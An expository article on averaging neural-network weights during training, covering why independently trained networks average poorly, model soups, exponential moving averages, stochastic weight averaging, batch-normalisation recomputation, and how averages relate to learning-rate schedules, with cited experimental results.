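# Weight averaging during neural-network training: running averages, pulls toward the mean, and generalisation

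## What it means to average networks, and why it usually fails

Weight averaging aims to improve a neural network by taking the mean of several versions of its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. The versions can be snapshots from one training run or separate networks from parallel runs. The result is a single network of the same size as each version, so it takes no more computation to run. Ruppert in 1988 and Polyak in 1990 studied such averages for simpler optimisation problems, and over the past decade the practice has spread through deep learning, from image classifiers to language models.

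Averaging the weights of several networks is easy, but whether the resulting network is any good depends on where the originals came from. Snapshots from late in one training run usually average well, while two networks that started from different random weights usually average to a useless one.

### How training moves the weights

ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 274,000 weights, and large language models have many billions. Training starts from random values, the initialisation, and lowers the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The standard method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient $g$ (the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest) and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

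$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, g.$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step, and the batch size is the number of examples used to compute each gradient. An epoch is one pass through the training data. CIFAR-100, a dataset common in this literature, has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in 100 classes, so a run of 300 epochs with batches of 64 takes roughly 230,000 steps. Generalisation is performance on data not used in training. It is usually measured by test accuracy, the share of test photographs that the finished network classifies correctly, or for language models by the loss on held-out text.

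Because every batch is a different sample, $g$ is the true gradient plus noise. Near a solution the true gradient shrinks towards zero and the noise does not, so the weights keep moving. A network with a single weight shows the effect. Let its loss be $\tfrac12 h w^2$, so that the best value is $w=0$ and $h$ measures how sharply the loss curves. If each batch adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the gradient, the weight never settles. It wanders around 0 with a variance that levels off at

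$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{h(2-\eta h)},$$

or about $\eta\sigma^2/2h$ when the learning rate is small. A higher learning rate widens the scatter, and a larger batch narrows it, because a gradient from more examples is less noisy. Any single position is off-centre, but the mean of many positions lies close to 0. That is the simplest case for averaging the snapshots of one run, although the loss of a real network is not a parabola.

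### What to average, and what to do with the average

A running average combines the weights of one network at successive moments of its training. The alternative is to average across a population, which is a set of copies of a network that train in parallel, typically on the same data but in different random orders and with different augmentations (random changes to the training images, such as blending two photographs). The population mean is the average of all members' weights at one moment.

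Weight averages can be used in three ways. The simplest is to compute the average once, when training ends. For a population of networks, this is the final merge, and the network it produces is the merged model. The second is to update the average during training but store it separately, so that it doesn't affect the run. The third, feedback, changes the training itself by copying the average into the weights being trained, or pulling them towards it, so that every later gradient is computed at a different point.

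Ensembling is older than weight averaging and takes more compute, because it runs every network and averages their predictions. For a linear model, the two methods give the same result, since the mean of $w_1 x$ and $w_2 x$ is the mean weight times $x$. Deep networks have nonlinear units, so the two methods can give very different predictions.

### Two correct networks whose average outputs zero

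A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value $|x|$. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a rectifier, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output is a weighted sum of the two results. With input weights $(1,-1)$ and output weights $(1,1)$, the network computes $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)=|x|$. A second network with input weights $(-1,1)$ and the same output weights also computes $|x|$, because it is the first network with its two units swapped. Averaging the two networks' weights gives input weights $(0,0)$, so the averaged network outputs zero for every $x$. Averaging their outputs instead, as an ensemble does, gives $|x|$.

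The same failure builds up gradually along the straight line between the two networks. A fraction $\lambda$ of the way along, the input weights are $(1-2\lambda,\,2\lambda-1)$ and the network computes $|1-2\lambda|\cdot|x|$. Its output falls to zero at the midpoint and then recovers.

The same freedom exists in every ordinary network. If $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are the weights and offsets that feed layer $\ell$ of hidden units, and $P$ is a permutation matrix that reorders those units, then the changes

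$$W'_\ell = P W_\ell,\qquad b'_\ell = P b_\ell,\qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

cancel out and the network computes exactly what it did before. This is permutation symmetry. A layer of $d$ units has $d!$ orderings, and the orderings of different layers multiply. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, put the total at $10^{3498}$ for a three-layer network with 512 units per layer and at $10^{55109}$ for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. Chance decides which ordering a given run arrives at, so two independent runs will practically never agree.

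The usual measure of the damage is the loss barrier between two networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ of similar loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$\max_{\lambda\in[0,1]}\ \mathcal{L}\big((1-\lambda)\theta_A+\lambda\theta_B\big)\;-\;\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_A)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\big).$$

In the toy example, with squared error and inputs whose mean square is 1, both endpoints have a loss of 0 and the midpoint has a loss of 1, so the barrier is 1. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the barrier between them is about zero (a "mode" is a solution found by training). A basin is a connected region of low loss, and networks in the same basin can usually be averaged without harm.

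Work from 2018 found curved low-loss paths between most pairs of separately trained solutions. But the average of two solutions is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that the loss there is often much higher than at either end.

### The collapse in numbers

Jolicoeur-Martineau, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)*, trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-100 from different random starts as a baseline for their own method. The network with the best held-out accuracy scored 79.94% on the test set, and the ensemble of all ten scored 84.38%. Averaging the ten networks' weights produced a network that scored 1.00%, the same as random guessing among 100 classes, even though the researchers had tried to match up the networks' units and had rescaled the averaged network's internal signals.

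In *WASH*, Fournier, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2024) ran a similar baseline without matching and gave all members the same initial weights. Sharing a starting point did not help. The third column of the table below comes from their experiment and the others from Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues. All figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Networks | Average after matching and rescaling | Plain average, same initial weights | Ensemble | Best single network |
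|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24.69 | 1.00 | 82.89 | 80.86 |
| 5 | 8.68 | 1.00 | 83.08 | 80.69 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 84.38 | 79.94 |

Fournier and colleagues trained three ResNet-50s on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. A plain average of their weights scored 0.10%, again no better than chance, while one of the networks alone scored about 74%.

Averaging does not always destroy accuracy completely. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also averaged VGG-11 networks trained on the ten-class CIFAR-10 without augmentation. The average of three networks reached 86.90%, compared with 92.10% for the best single network, but the average of ten reached only 53.34%. Their most telling control used ten single-layer classifiers of handwritten digits, which have no hidden units to reorder. Their plain weight average scored 93.62%, above the classifiers' mean individual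 accuracy of 92.76%.

### Putting the units back in order

If averaging fails only because the two networks order their units differently, reordering the units of one to match the other should fix it. Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that most solutions SGD finds would lie in one basin after suitable permutations, and Ainsworth and colleagues built three methods to look for these permutations. Activation matching runs the training data through both networks and pairs the units whose outputs are most alike, which is a standard assignment problem with fast exact algorithms. Weight matching uses no data and pairs units with similar weights. Reordering one layer changes what the next layer should match, and finding an exact solution is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers. The algorithm therefore improves one layer at a time until nothing changes, which takes seconds to a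 few minutes. The third method searches for the permutation by gradient descent on the loss of the midpoint network. It gives the best results but takes by far the most computation.

The results were impressive but limited. On the simple digit dataset MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between two ResNet-20s only when both were much wider than standard. *BUMP* (2026) gives the conditions as 16 to 32 times the normal width and one particular kind of normalisation layer. On ImageNet, the barrier fell by 67% but remained substantial. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of solutions that no permutation can connect. Ordinary training would not find them, which suggests that linear connectivity, where it appears, comes from the way SGD trains and not from the architecture alone.

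The remaining trouble arises partly because matched units are only similar. The average of two signals with equal variance and correlation $\rho$ has only $(1+\rho)/2$ times the variance of either, and this shrinkage compounds from layer to layer, as a milder form of the shrinking output in the toy network. REPAIR, a correction that Jordan and colleagues published in 2022, rescales each unit in the averaged network so that the mean and spread of its signal match those of the original networks. This helps a good deal, and it extended the matching results to networks with other kinds of normalisation, or none.

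Aligning more than two networks is harder still. Ainsworth and colleagues' algorithm for this case matches each network to the mean of the others, but *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this mean need not lie in any basin. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, avoids the problem by mapping all the networks to a common reference ordering at once. In Crisostomi's tests with five networks on CIFAR-100, the plain average had 1% test accuracy for both ResNet designs. Alignment plus REPAIR raised this to 46% and 49%, still far below the accuracy of an ordinary well-trained classifier on this dataset.

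Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, used a broader class of symmetries than permutations and found low-barrier or barrier-free lines between independently trained Vision Transformers and between GPT-2 language models. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that sufficiently wide networks average well without reordering, provided one recalibrates the confidence of the merged model's outputs. Permutations therefore explain much of the failure of averaging, but probably not all of it, and extra width can hide the failure. Neither result gives a routine way to merge networks of normal width after training, and most methods that people use in practice instead keep the networks from drifting apart.

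### When averaging does work

One way to do that is to share the first part of training. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, finished training each copy with its own data order and augmentations, and then measured the error along the straight line between the results. They counted a network as stable if the error rose by less than two percentage points. With $k=0$, when the copies shared only their initial weights, all but the smallest network failed, and error on the line climbed to the level of random guessing. A short period of shared training was enough to fix this:

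| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of the run |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Early training settles which basin the network will end up in. Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, but that does not explain the result. When Frankle and colleagues gave copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length run after the split, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, the curves were indistinguishable from those without the extra training.

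In fine-tuning, every copy starts from one network already trained on a large general dataset and continues training on a narrower task. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned CLIP, a network pretrained on pairs of images and captions, on ImageNet 72 times with randomly chosen settings. A uniform soup, the plain average of all 72, scored 79.97%, slightly worse than the best single model at 80.38%. Some of the runs had used high learning rates and left the common basin. Lee and Ngo (2025), in *On Defining Neural Averaging*, suggest one reason such runs hurt the average. Gradient descent on a simple quadratic bowl produces exactly the uniform average if it visits one finished network per step with step sizes $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on, but a single bowl is a poor description of networks that sit in different regions.

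The greedy soup leaves out stray members. It sorts the models by accuracy on held-out data, starts with the best, and tries adding each of the others in turn, keeping a model only if the average's accuracy does not fall. On the CLIP models, it kept five and reached 81.03% accuracy, close to the ensemble's 81.19%. Across five test sets of unusual images, such as sketches and objects in odd positions, it averaged 50.75%, compared with 47.83% for the best single model.

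The same procedure also tests whether networks share a basin. When Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues applied it to populations trained from scratch, it kept one network out of ten every time on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and one out of three on ImageNet. With fine-tuned populations, it kept two out of two, three out of four and three out of five.

Being close together is not sufficient, though, because identical networks gain nothing from averaging. Wortsman and colleagues found that the benefit of averaging two fine-tuned models grew with the angle between the directions in which they had moved from their common start. They also derived an approximation for the gap in loss between a soup of two models and an ensemble of the same two:

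$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}-\mathcal{L}^{\text{ens}}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2\mathcal{L}^{\text{soup}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}[\Delta f]\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the second model, $\beta$ a calibration factor and $\Delta f$ the difference between the two models' raw outputs. A loss that curves upwards between the models favours the soup. Disagreement between them favours the ensemble, most of all where the soup's own predictions are uncertain. The formula tracked the measured gaps well once they left out the highest learning rate. Fournier and colleagues describe the same tension as a trade-off between diversity and averageability: the members must differ enough to be worth combining and stay close enough to be combined at all.

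Feeding averages back into training is one way to manage that trade-off. Regularly averaging the networks, or gently pulling them towards the population mean, can keep them in one basin from the first epoch even if they started at different random points. A single run can also use feedback from its own running average. But feedback removes some of the variety that makes averaging useful. The question is whether averaging repeatedly during training gives better generalisation than averaging only at the end, both for a single run and for a population. A fair comparison has to count compute, since training a population of ten takes ten times as much compute as training one network. It also has to separate the effect of averaging from gains that a lower learning rate would have produced. Most of the controlled experiments date from 2018 to 2024 and use image classifiers, so it is unclear how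 far their results carry over to language models.

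## Keeping a running average of one training run

A running average that is not fed back into training does not change the run. Any gain must therefore come from the averaged weights making a better network than the run's final weights.

### The classical version

In the classical theory of SGD, for losses with a single minimum, the step size has to shrink as the search goes on, and the best achievable error in the loss falls in proportion to $1/k$ after $k$ steps. Steps of size $R/k$ reach that rate, but only if $R$ suits the curvature of the loss, which is usually unknown. A poor guess can make convergence very slow. Polyak and Ruppert found a way round this. As *Why Random Reshuffling Beats Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2015) explains, one takes larger steps of size $R/k^s$, with $s$ between ½ and 1, and returns the mean of all the weights visited:

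$$\bar w_k=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i .$$

The larger steps make the weights swing more widely about the minimum, but averaging the weights cancels most of the swing and doesn't require knowing the curvature. Polyak and Juditsky proved the main theorem in 1992. They showed that the error of the mean after $k$ steps, multiplied by $\sqrt k$, approaches a normal distribution with the optimal covariance. The theorem is given in *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (Lakshmanan, 2026).

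This Polyak–Ruppert average counts the first step as heavily as the last. This does no harm in the limit of many steps, but a neural network's early weights are poor, so most practical averages leave them out or reduce their contribution. Tail averaging uses only the weights after some chosen step. A sliding window over the latest $m$ sets of weights adapts as training proceeds, but it requires storing all $m$ sets so that the oldest can be dropped.

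### The exponential moving average

An exponential moving average (EMA) gets nearly the effect of a sliding window from one stored set of weights. After each step it mixes in a little of the newest weights $w_t$:

$$\bar w_t=\alpha\,\bar w_{t-1}+(1-\alpha)\,w_t .$$

The decay $\alpha$ is a number slightly below 1. Weights from $k$ steps ago have a share of $(1-\alpha)\alpha^k$ in the average. With $\alpha=0.99$, the newest weights count for 1%, those from 69 steps back for half as much, and the latest 100 steps together for 63%. An EMA is usually described as having a window of $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps, which is 100 steps for a decay of 0.99 and 10,000 for 0.9999, although older weights never quite drop out.

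The effect of a given decay depends on how often the average updates. An average that updates every 16 steps with a decay of 0.998 has a window of 500 updates, or 8,000 steps, and matches one that updates at every step with a decay of 0.999875. *TRACER* (2026) notes that the decay typically needs retuning when the length of the run changes, because it sets the window in steps.

For most networks, keeping a running average takes little extra memory or computation. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, use as their example a version of ResNet-50 with 23.7 million weights, and a second copy of these takes about 90 megabytes. Each update is a weighted sum of two lists of numbers, which takes far less computation than a gradient. Morales-Brotons and colleagues updated the average every 16 steps and found no difference from updating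 it at every step. For the largest models, though, even one extra copy of the weights takes a burdensome amount of memory.

### How much noise an average removes

In the one-weight network with loss $\tfrac12 h w^2$, each SGD step multiplies the weight by $b=1-\eta h$ and adds fresh noise. If the learning rate times the curvature, $\eta h$, is 0.1, then $b=0.9$, and two weights $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $0.9^k$. Because of this correlation, averaging ten successive weights reduces the noise much less than averaging ten independent ones would.

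Let $V$ be the variance of the raw weight once it has stopped drifting. The variance of the EMA is a sum over all pairs of past weights, which has a closed form:

$$V(1-\alpha)^2\sum_{j,k\ge 0}\alpha^{j+k}\,b^{|j-k|}\;=\;V\cdot\frac{1-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha b}{1-\alpha b}.$$

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA*, derive the same ratio. The first fraction is what remains of the noise if successive weights are independent. The second is the penalty for their correlation. With $\alpha=0.99$ and $b=0.9$ the fractions are 0.0050 and 17.3, so the EMA keeps about 0.087 of the raw variance, and its typical distance from the best value is about 30% of the raw weight's. Other decays give:

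| Decay | Window (steps) | Share of the raw variance that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.087 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0094 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 0.00095 |

On a parabola, a higher learning rate scatters the raw weights more widely but adds hardly any noise to their average. Larger steps also make successive weights less alike, and for long windows the two effects cancel. The variance is about $\sigma^2/(h^2n)$ for a uniform average of $n$ weights and about $(1-\alpha)\sigma^2/(2h^2)$ for an EMA, and neither depends on the learning rate. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) calls this cancellation somewhat surprising. The noise in a uniform average keeps falling during the run, while the noise in an EMA levels off at a value set by the decay. In practice, according to the same paper, the EMA still typically does much better, because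 the share of the very early weights shrinks so quickly.

Averaging removes the weights' scatter around a central point, but that point may not be the minimum of the loss. Hu and colleagues construct a loss that curves more steeply on one side of its minimum than on the other. With a constant learning rate, SGD wanders around a point slightly on the flatter side, and an EMA of any length settles on that point.

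### The price is lag

An average of past weights is partly an average of worse weights. Suppose the weight in the example starts at a distance of 1 from the best value, and ignore the noise. After 50 steps the raw weight is at $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$. An EMA with decay 0.99 that starts from the same point is at

$$1.1\times0.99^{50}-0.1\times0.9^{50}\approx0.67,$$

so it has covered only a third of the distance. With $h=1$, noise of variance 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the EMA becomes the better estimate after roughly 160 steps. A decay of 0.999 removes far more noise in the end but needs about 1,500 steps to catch up. A common fix is to begin with a low decay and raise it. Morales-Brotons and colleagues cap the decay at $(t+1)/(t+10)$ at time $t$, which lets the average follow the weights closely at first.

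Block and Zhang (2025), in *EMA Without the Lag*, correct the error directly. Their idea is easiest to see in the one-weight case with the best value at an unknown $w^*$. Each noiseless step moves the weight by $-\eta h(w_t-w^*)$. Adding up $n$ steps and rearranging gives

$$w^*=\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}w_t+\frac{w_n-w_0}{\eta h\,n}.$$

The plain average misses the target by a computable amount proportional to how far the run has travelled. In the example, the uniform average after 50 steps is 0.199, and adding the correction of −0.199 gives exactly 0. For noisy gradients, Block and Zhang proved in a continuous-time version of the model that the corrected average is unbiased and has the lowest squared error possible for any unbiased estimate. The uncorrected average has an extra error from its starting point, which fades only as training lengthens.

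In a real network, $h$ is a matrix too large to store. Block and Zhang's method, BEMA (bias-corrected EMA), replaces the inverse of $h$ with a single number $c_t$ that shrinks over time, and uses $\bar w_t+c_t(w_t-w_0)$ as the final weights. It needs two extra copies of the weights, one for the EMA and one for the starting point. Block and Zhang updated the EMA only every 400 steps.

BEMA was tested by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on Tulu-3-SFT, a public collection of instruction-following examples. The plain EMA improved more slowly than the raw weights at first but finished with a lower test loss. BEMA reached a lower loss than both, and higher accuracy in fewer steps on BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The accuracy figures come from 64 and 128 prompts, with 50 sampled answers to each, so small differences between the curves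 mean little. BEMA also lowered the loss on Gemma3-1B and Llama3.2-1B, but the accuracy gains for Llama were modest.

For Gemma, the gains on BoolQ were most pronounced with averaging switched off, when BEMA only pushed the weights further in the direction they had already moved. Some of BEMA's benefit therefore probably comes from extrapolation rather than noise reduction. Pushing the weights too far made accuracy on BoolQ collapse.

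### Stochastic weight averaging

Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018) brought uniform averaging into deep learning in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*. They noted that some practitioners already kept an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights while lowering the learning rate, and that this performed about as well as ordinary SGD. Their method, stochastic weight averaging (SWA), averages weights collected while the learning rate stays fairly high.

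SWA starts from a network that has gone through all of its normal training, or a large part of it, such as 75%. Training then continues in one of two ways. The learning rate can stay constant, in which case SWA takes a snapshot of the weights after every epoch. Or it can follow a repeating cycle, falling in a straight line from a high value to a low one and then jumping straight back up, and SWA takes the snapshot at the low point. Each new snapshot $w$ joins the $n$ already in the average:

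$$\bar w\leftarrow\frac{n\,\bar w+w}{n+1}.$$

Izmailov and colleagues made the learning rate jump in each cycle so that the run would move between snapshots, and they cared less about the accuracy of any one snapshot. A constant rate explores even more widely but gives less accurate snapshots. When they plotted test error in a plane through points of one run, the snapshots lay around the edge of a region of low error and their average lay inside it. Noise in many dimensions would produce this pattern, because if each of a million weights is slightly off, every snapshot lies at about the same distance from the centre and practically none lies near it.

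SWA used roughly 10% more memory, because the signals inside the network take up much more room during training than the weights do. It added negligible training time, since the average is updated at most once per epoch. For three classifier designs, SWA improved test accuracy by more than 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and more than 0.4 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, ten epochs of SWA added 0.8 points for ResNet-50. Izmailov and colleagues attributed these gains to flatter minima, an explanation that has since been much debated.

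### Why long averages break batch normalisation

SWA ends with an extra pass over the training data, and without it the averaged network can fail badly. Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation layers. During training, such a layer recentres and rescales each unit's signal using its mean and spread over the current batch. At test time it uses a stored mean and spread, accumulated over recent training batches. Those stored values come from the networks that the run passed through, not from the averaged network, so the extra pass recomputes them.

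Averaging the stored statistics along with the weights does not solve the problem. If a unit sums its inputs with weights $w$, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1, its signal has variance $|w|^2$. Suppose each snapshot's weights are a common centre $c$ plus noise of squared length $s$. The snapshots' signals then have an average variance of about $|c|^2+s$, but the averaged network's signal has a variance close to $|c|^2$, because averaging cancels the noise. A layer that rescales using the snapshots' average variance therefore makes the averaged network's signal too small, and the error passes to the next layer. Merging separately trained networks causes a similar shrinkage.

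The fix is to run the training data once through the averaged network, without gradients, and record the correct means and spreads. When Morales-Brotons and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and kept these statistics as a moving average, the EMAs with the longest windows broke down. The same EMAs recovered fully once they recomputed the statistics after each epoch, so the averaged weights had been fine.

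Recomputation also changed which window was best. In the final ResNet-18 runs on CIFAR-100, the best EMA without recomputation had a window of about 2,000 steps and scored 77.99%. With recomputation, an EMA with a window of 8,000 steps, about 20 epochs, scored 78.54%. The improvement ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 points across the four networks that used batch normalisation. The fifth network, a VGG-16 without batch normalisation, serves as a control, and its two versions scored 73.64% and 73.62%.

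One pass over the data takes little computation at the end of a run, but repeating it takes a lot when a method needs the average throughout training. Such methods usually use shorter windows. Transformers, the design behind current language models, do not use batch normalisation, so they do not need this pass.

### A controlled test of the two averages

Morales-Brotons and colleagues ran one of the few studies that isolate weight averaging from the rest of the training recipe. They trained ResNet-18, VGG-16 and WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-100, and also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The CIFAR runs lasted 200 epochs and the Tiny-ImageNet runs 150. The learning rate rose for five epochs and then fell towards zero along a cosine curve.

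Each run kept five EMAs at once, with decays from 0.968 to 0.998 applied every 16 steps, giving windows of 500 to 8,000 steps. Because an EMA does not affect the training run it averages, one run was enough to compare all five.

They also set aside a random 20% of the training images to choose the initial learning rate and the epoch at which to take the EMA. They then retrained on all the training images with those choices and measured test accuracy. Every figure is the mean of three runs. The EMA results below use a decay of 0.998, the epoch with the best held-out accuracy, and recomputed batch-normalisation statistics.

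| Dataset | Network | SGD, test accuracy (%) | EMA (%) | SWA (%) | Test loss, SGD → EMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.63 | 78.55 | 78.69 | 1.02 → 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 72.82 | 73.64 | 73.28 | 1.77 → 1.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 81.07 | 82.72 | 82.71 | 0.78 → 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.25 | 95.62 | 95.75 | 0.22 → 0.15 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 66.03 | 67.97 | 68.11 | 1.60 → 1.35 |

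The EMA beat the final SGD weights in every row, by 0.4 to 1.9 points. EMA and SWA performed similarly, never differing by more than 0.4 points, and repeated runs of the same method typically varied by 0.1 to 0.3.

The EMA's accuracy on the held-out images peaked on average between epochs 127 and 150 of 200 on the CIFAR datasets, and at epoch 101 of 150 on Tiny-ImageNet. The SGD weights peaked at or near the end. So the EMA was better and needed about a quarter less training, if one knew when to stop.

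Longer windows reach their best accuracy later, though. When the researchers recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics after every epoch on CIFAR-100, the best test accuracy rose steadily from 78.04% with the shortest window, at epoch 137, to 79.06% with the longest, at epoch 166. These peaks were picked from the test curve, so they slightly overstate the accuracy.

The EMA got worse after its peak because the falling learning rate almost stopped the raw weights from changing, and the average became nearly the same as them. In another run, the researchers cut the learning rate by a factor of five at three fixed epochs, a common schedule, and the EMA only matched SGD. The gain seems to depend on averaging while the learning rate is still fairly high, which fits the suggestion in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) that averaging may substitute for lowering it.

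### Wrong labels, confidence and transfer

The largest gains in the study came when many training labels were wrong. About 40% of the human-made labels in CIFAR-100N are incorrect. A ResNet-34 trained on it with SGD reached 55.5% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, while its EMA reached 65.15%. The EMA's accuracy peaked around epoch 100 and fell back to SGD's level by the end of training.

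The raw run eventually fits every wrong label, and the EMA does so later. By the time the EMA got 90% of the correctly labelled training images right, it had also fitted 28.8% of the wrong labels, compared with 68.2% for SGD at the same stage. On CIFAR-10N, where about 40% of the labels are also wrong, the EMA improved accuracy from about 78% to 86.7%. Methods designed for noisy labels can do better. DivideMix, which trains two networks at once and corrects labels during training, scored 71.13% on CIFAR-100N and 92.56% on CIFAR-10N.

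For the remaining tests, Morales-Brotons and colleagues used the EMA from the epoch with the lowest held-out loss, which comes earlier than the epoch with the best accuracy. The EMA lowered calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and how often it is right, from 20.6% to 8.1% for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 and from 11.8% to 9.5% for ResNet-18. For the WideResNet, the drop from 6.4% to 6.2% was within the noise. The EMA kept most of its advantage after temperature scaling, a standard correction that rescales all of a network's confidences by one factor, although on Tiny-ImageNet it was then marginally worse.

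EMA models from separate runs also agreed more often than SGD models did. Two SGD-trained ResNet-18s gave different answers on 18.8% of the CIFAR-100 test images, and two EMA models on 11.7%.

To test transfer, they froze a ResNet-18 trained on one dataset and trained only a new final layer on another. With features learned on Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 52.77% using the SGD weights and 57.78% using the EMA weights. The EMA weights also did better on the other three dataset pairs, by 2.4 to 4.5 points.

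The study covers only image classification, and its authors say the benefits may not hold for other tasks. In all of these results, the average was never copied back into the training run. Copying it back once per epoch lowered accuracy.

### How much it helps elsewhere

Averaging can also hide problems in the raw run when the training set is small. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a two-layer network that solves puzzles by repeatedly applying itself to its own draft answer. Its Sudoku test has only 1,000 training puzzles, each reshuffled 1,000 times, and 423,000 test puzzles. The version with about 5 million weights solved 79.9% of the test puzzles without an EMA and 87.4% with one, using a decay of 0.999. The EMA reduced failures by more than a third and requires almost no extra computing resources.

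Jolicoeur-Martineau attributes the gain to the EMA preventing sharp collapses, since an earlier model of this type overfitted quickly on small datasets and then diverged. The comparison covers only the Sudoku dataset and reports no spread across repeated runs, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain, though a gap of 7.5 points on such a large test set is hard to dismiss.

Image generators depend on EMA on a much larger scale. Hu and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, with 675 million weights, a constant learning rate and an EMA decay of 0.9999. After 400,000 steps, the EMA weights reached an FID of 9.2. FID is a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, so lower is better. At the checkpoints they evaluated, the raw weights scored about 1.8 to 4.4 points worse than the EMA. A constant learning rate keeps the raw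 weights scattering until the end of training, which leaves plenty of noise for the average to remove.

The effect can also be small. In *Poolformer* (2025), a model of raw audio with 7 million weights, an EMA with decay 0.999 made the test curve smoother but only slightly better.

A smoother curve is useful in itself because it makes it easier to choose when to stop training. Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble of Averages*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on wildlife photographs from some camera locations and tested them on photographs from another. Test accuracy fluctuated during training while accuracy on held-out images from the familiar locations stayed steady, so the familiar images did not reliably show which checkpoint was best. The rank correlation between the two accuracies ranged from 0.03 to 0.30 across the four test locations. With a uniform average of the weights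 that began near the start of fine-tuning, the correlation rose to between 0.52 and 0.90. Starting the average so early did no harm here, presumably because a pretrained network's first weights are already good.

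## Running averages compared with lowering the learning rate

Most training runs reduce the noise in their final weights by lowering the learning rate towards zero, because smaller steps scatter the weights less. A running average removes the same noise, so it may add nothing to a run that already follows a good schedule. Part-way through the run, the EMAs of image classifiers described above beat SGD with a fully lowered learning rate, but their advantage shrank towards the end.

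### An average is a run with smaller last steps

Suppose a run starts at weights $\theta_0$ and takes three steps, and let $g_i$ be the amount that step $i$ subtracts, learning rate included. The run passes through four sets of weights, $\theta_0$ to $\theta_3$. The last of them contains all three steps, and the first contains none. Their mean is

$$\theta_0-\tfrac34 g_1-\tfrac12 g_2-\tfrac14 g_3 .$$

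The run would have ended at this point if its learning rate had fallen linearly and the three batches had given the same gradients.

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, give the general rule. If the average puts weight $c_j$ on snapshot $\theta_j$, then

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}c_j\theta_j=\theta_0-\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i=\sum_{j=i}^{k}c_j .$$

Averaging scales each step by the total weight of the snapshots taken after it. Conversely, any schedule of scaling factors $w_1\ge w_2\ge\dots\ge w_k$ between 0 and 1 corresponds to an average with weights $c_k=w_k$, $c_j=w_j-w_{j+1}$ for $1\le j<k$, and $c_0=1-w_1$. For example, averaging only the first and last snapshots, with equal weight, is equivalent to halving the learning rate throughout.

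Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2023), in *Training trajectories, mini-batch losses and the curious role of the learning rate*, had earlier worked out the schedules that match the common averages. Here $\eta$ is the learning rate of the raw run and $i$ counts the last $k$ steps:

| Average | Equivalent learning rate at step $i$ |
|---|---|
| Uniform average of the last $k$ sets of weights | $\eta\,(k+1-i)/k$ |
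| Mean of two sets of weights $k$ steps apart | $\eta/2$ |
| EMA with decay $\alpha$ | $\eta\,(1-\alpha^{k-i})$ |

With a decay of 0.99, the running average includes half of an update made 69 steps before the end of training and almost all of one made 500 steps before the end.

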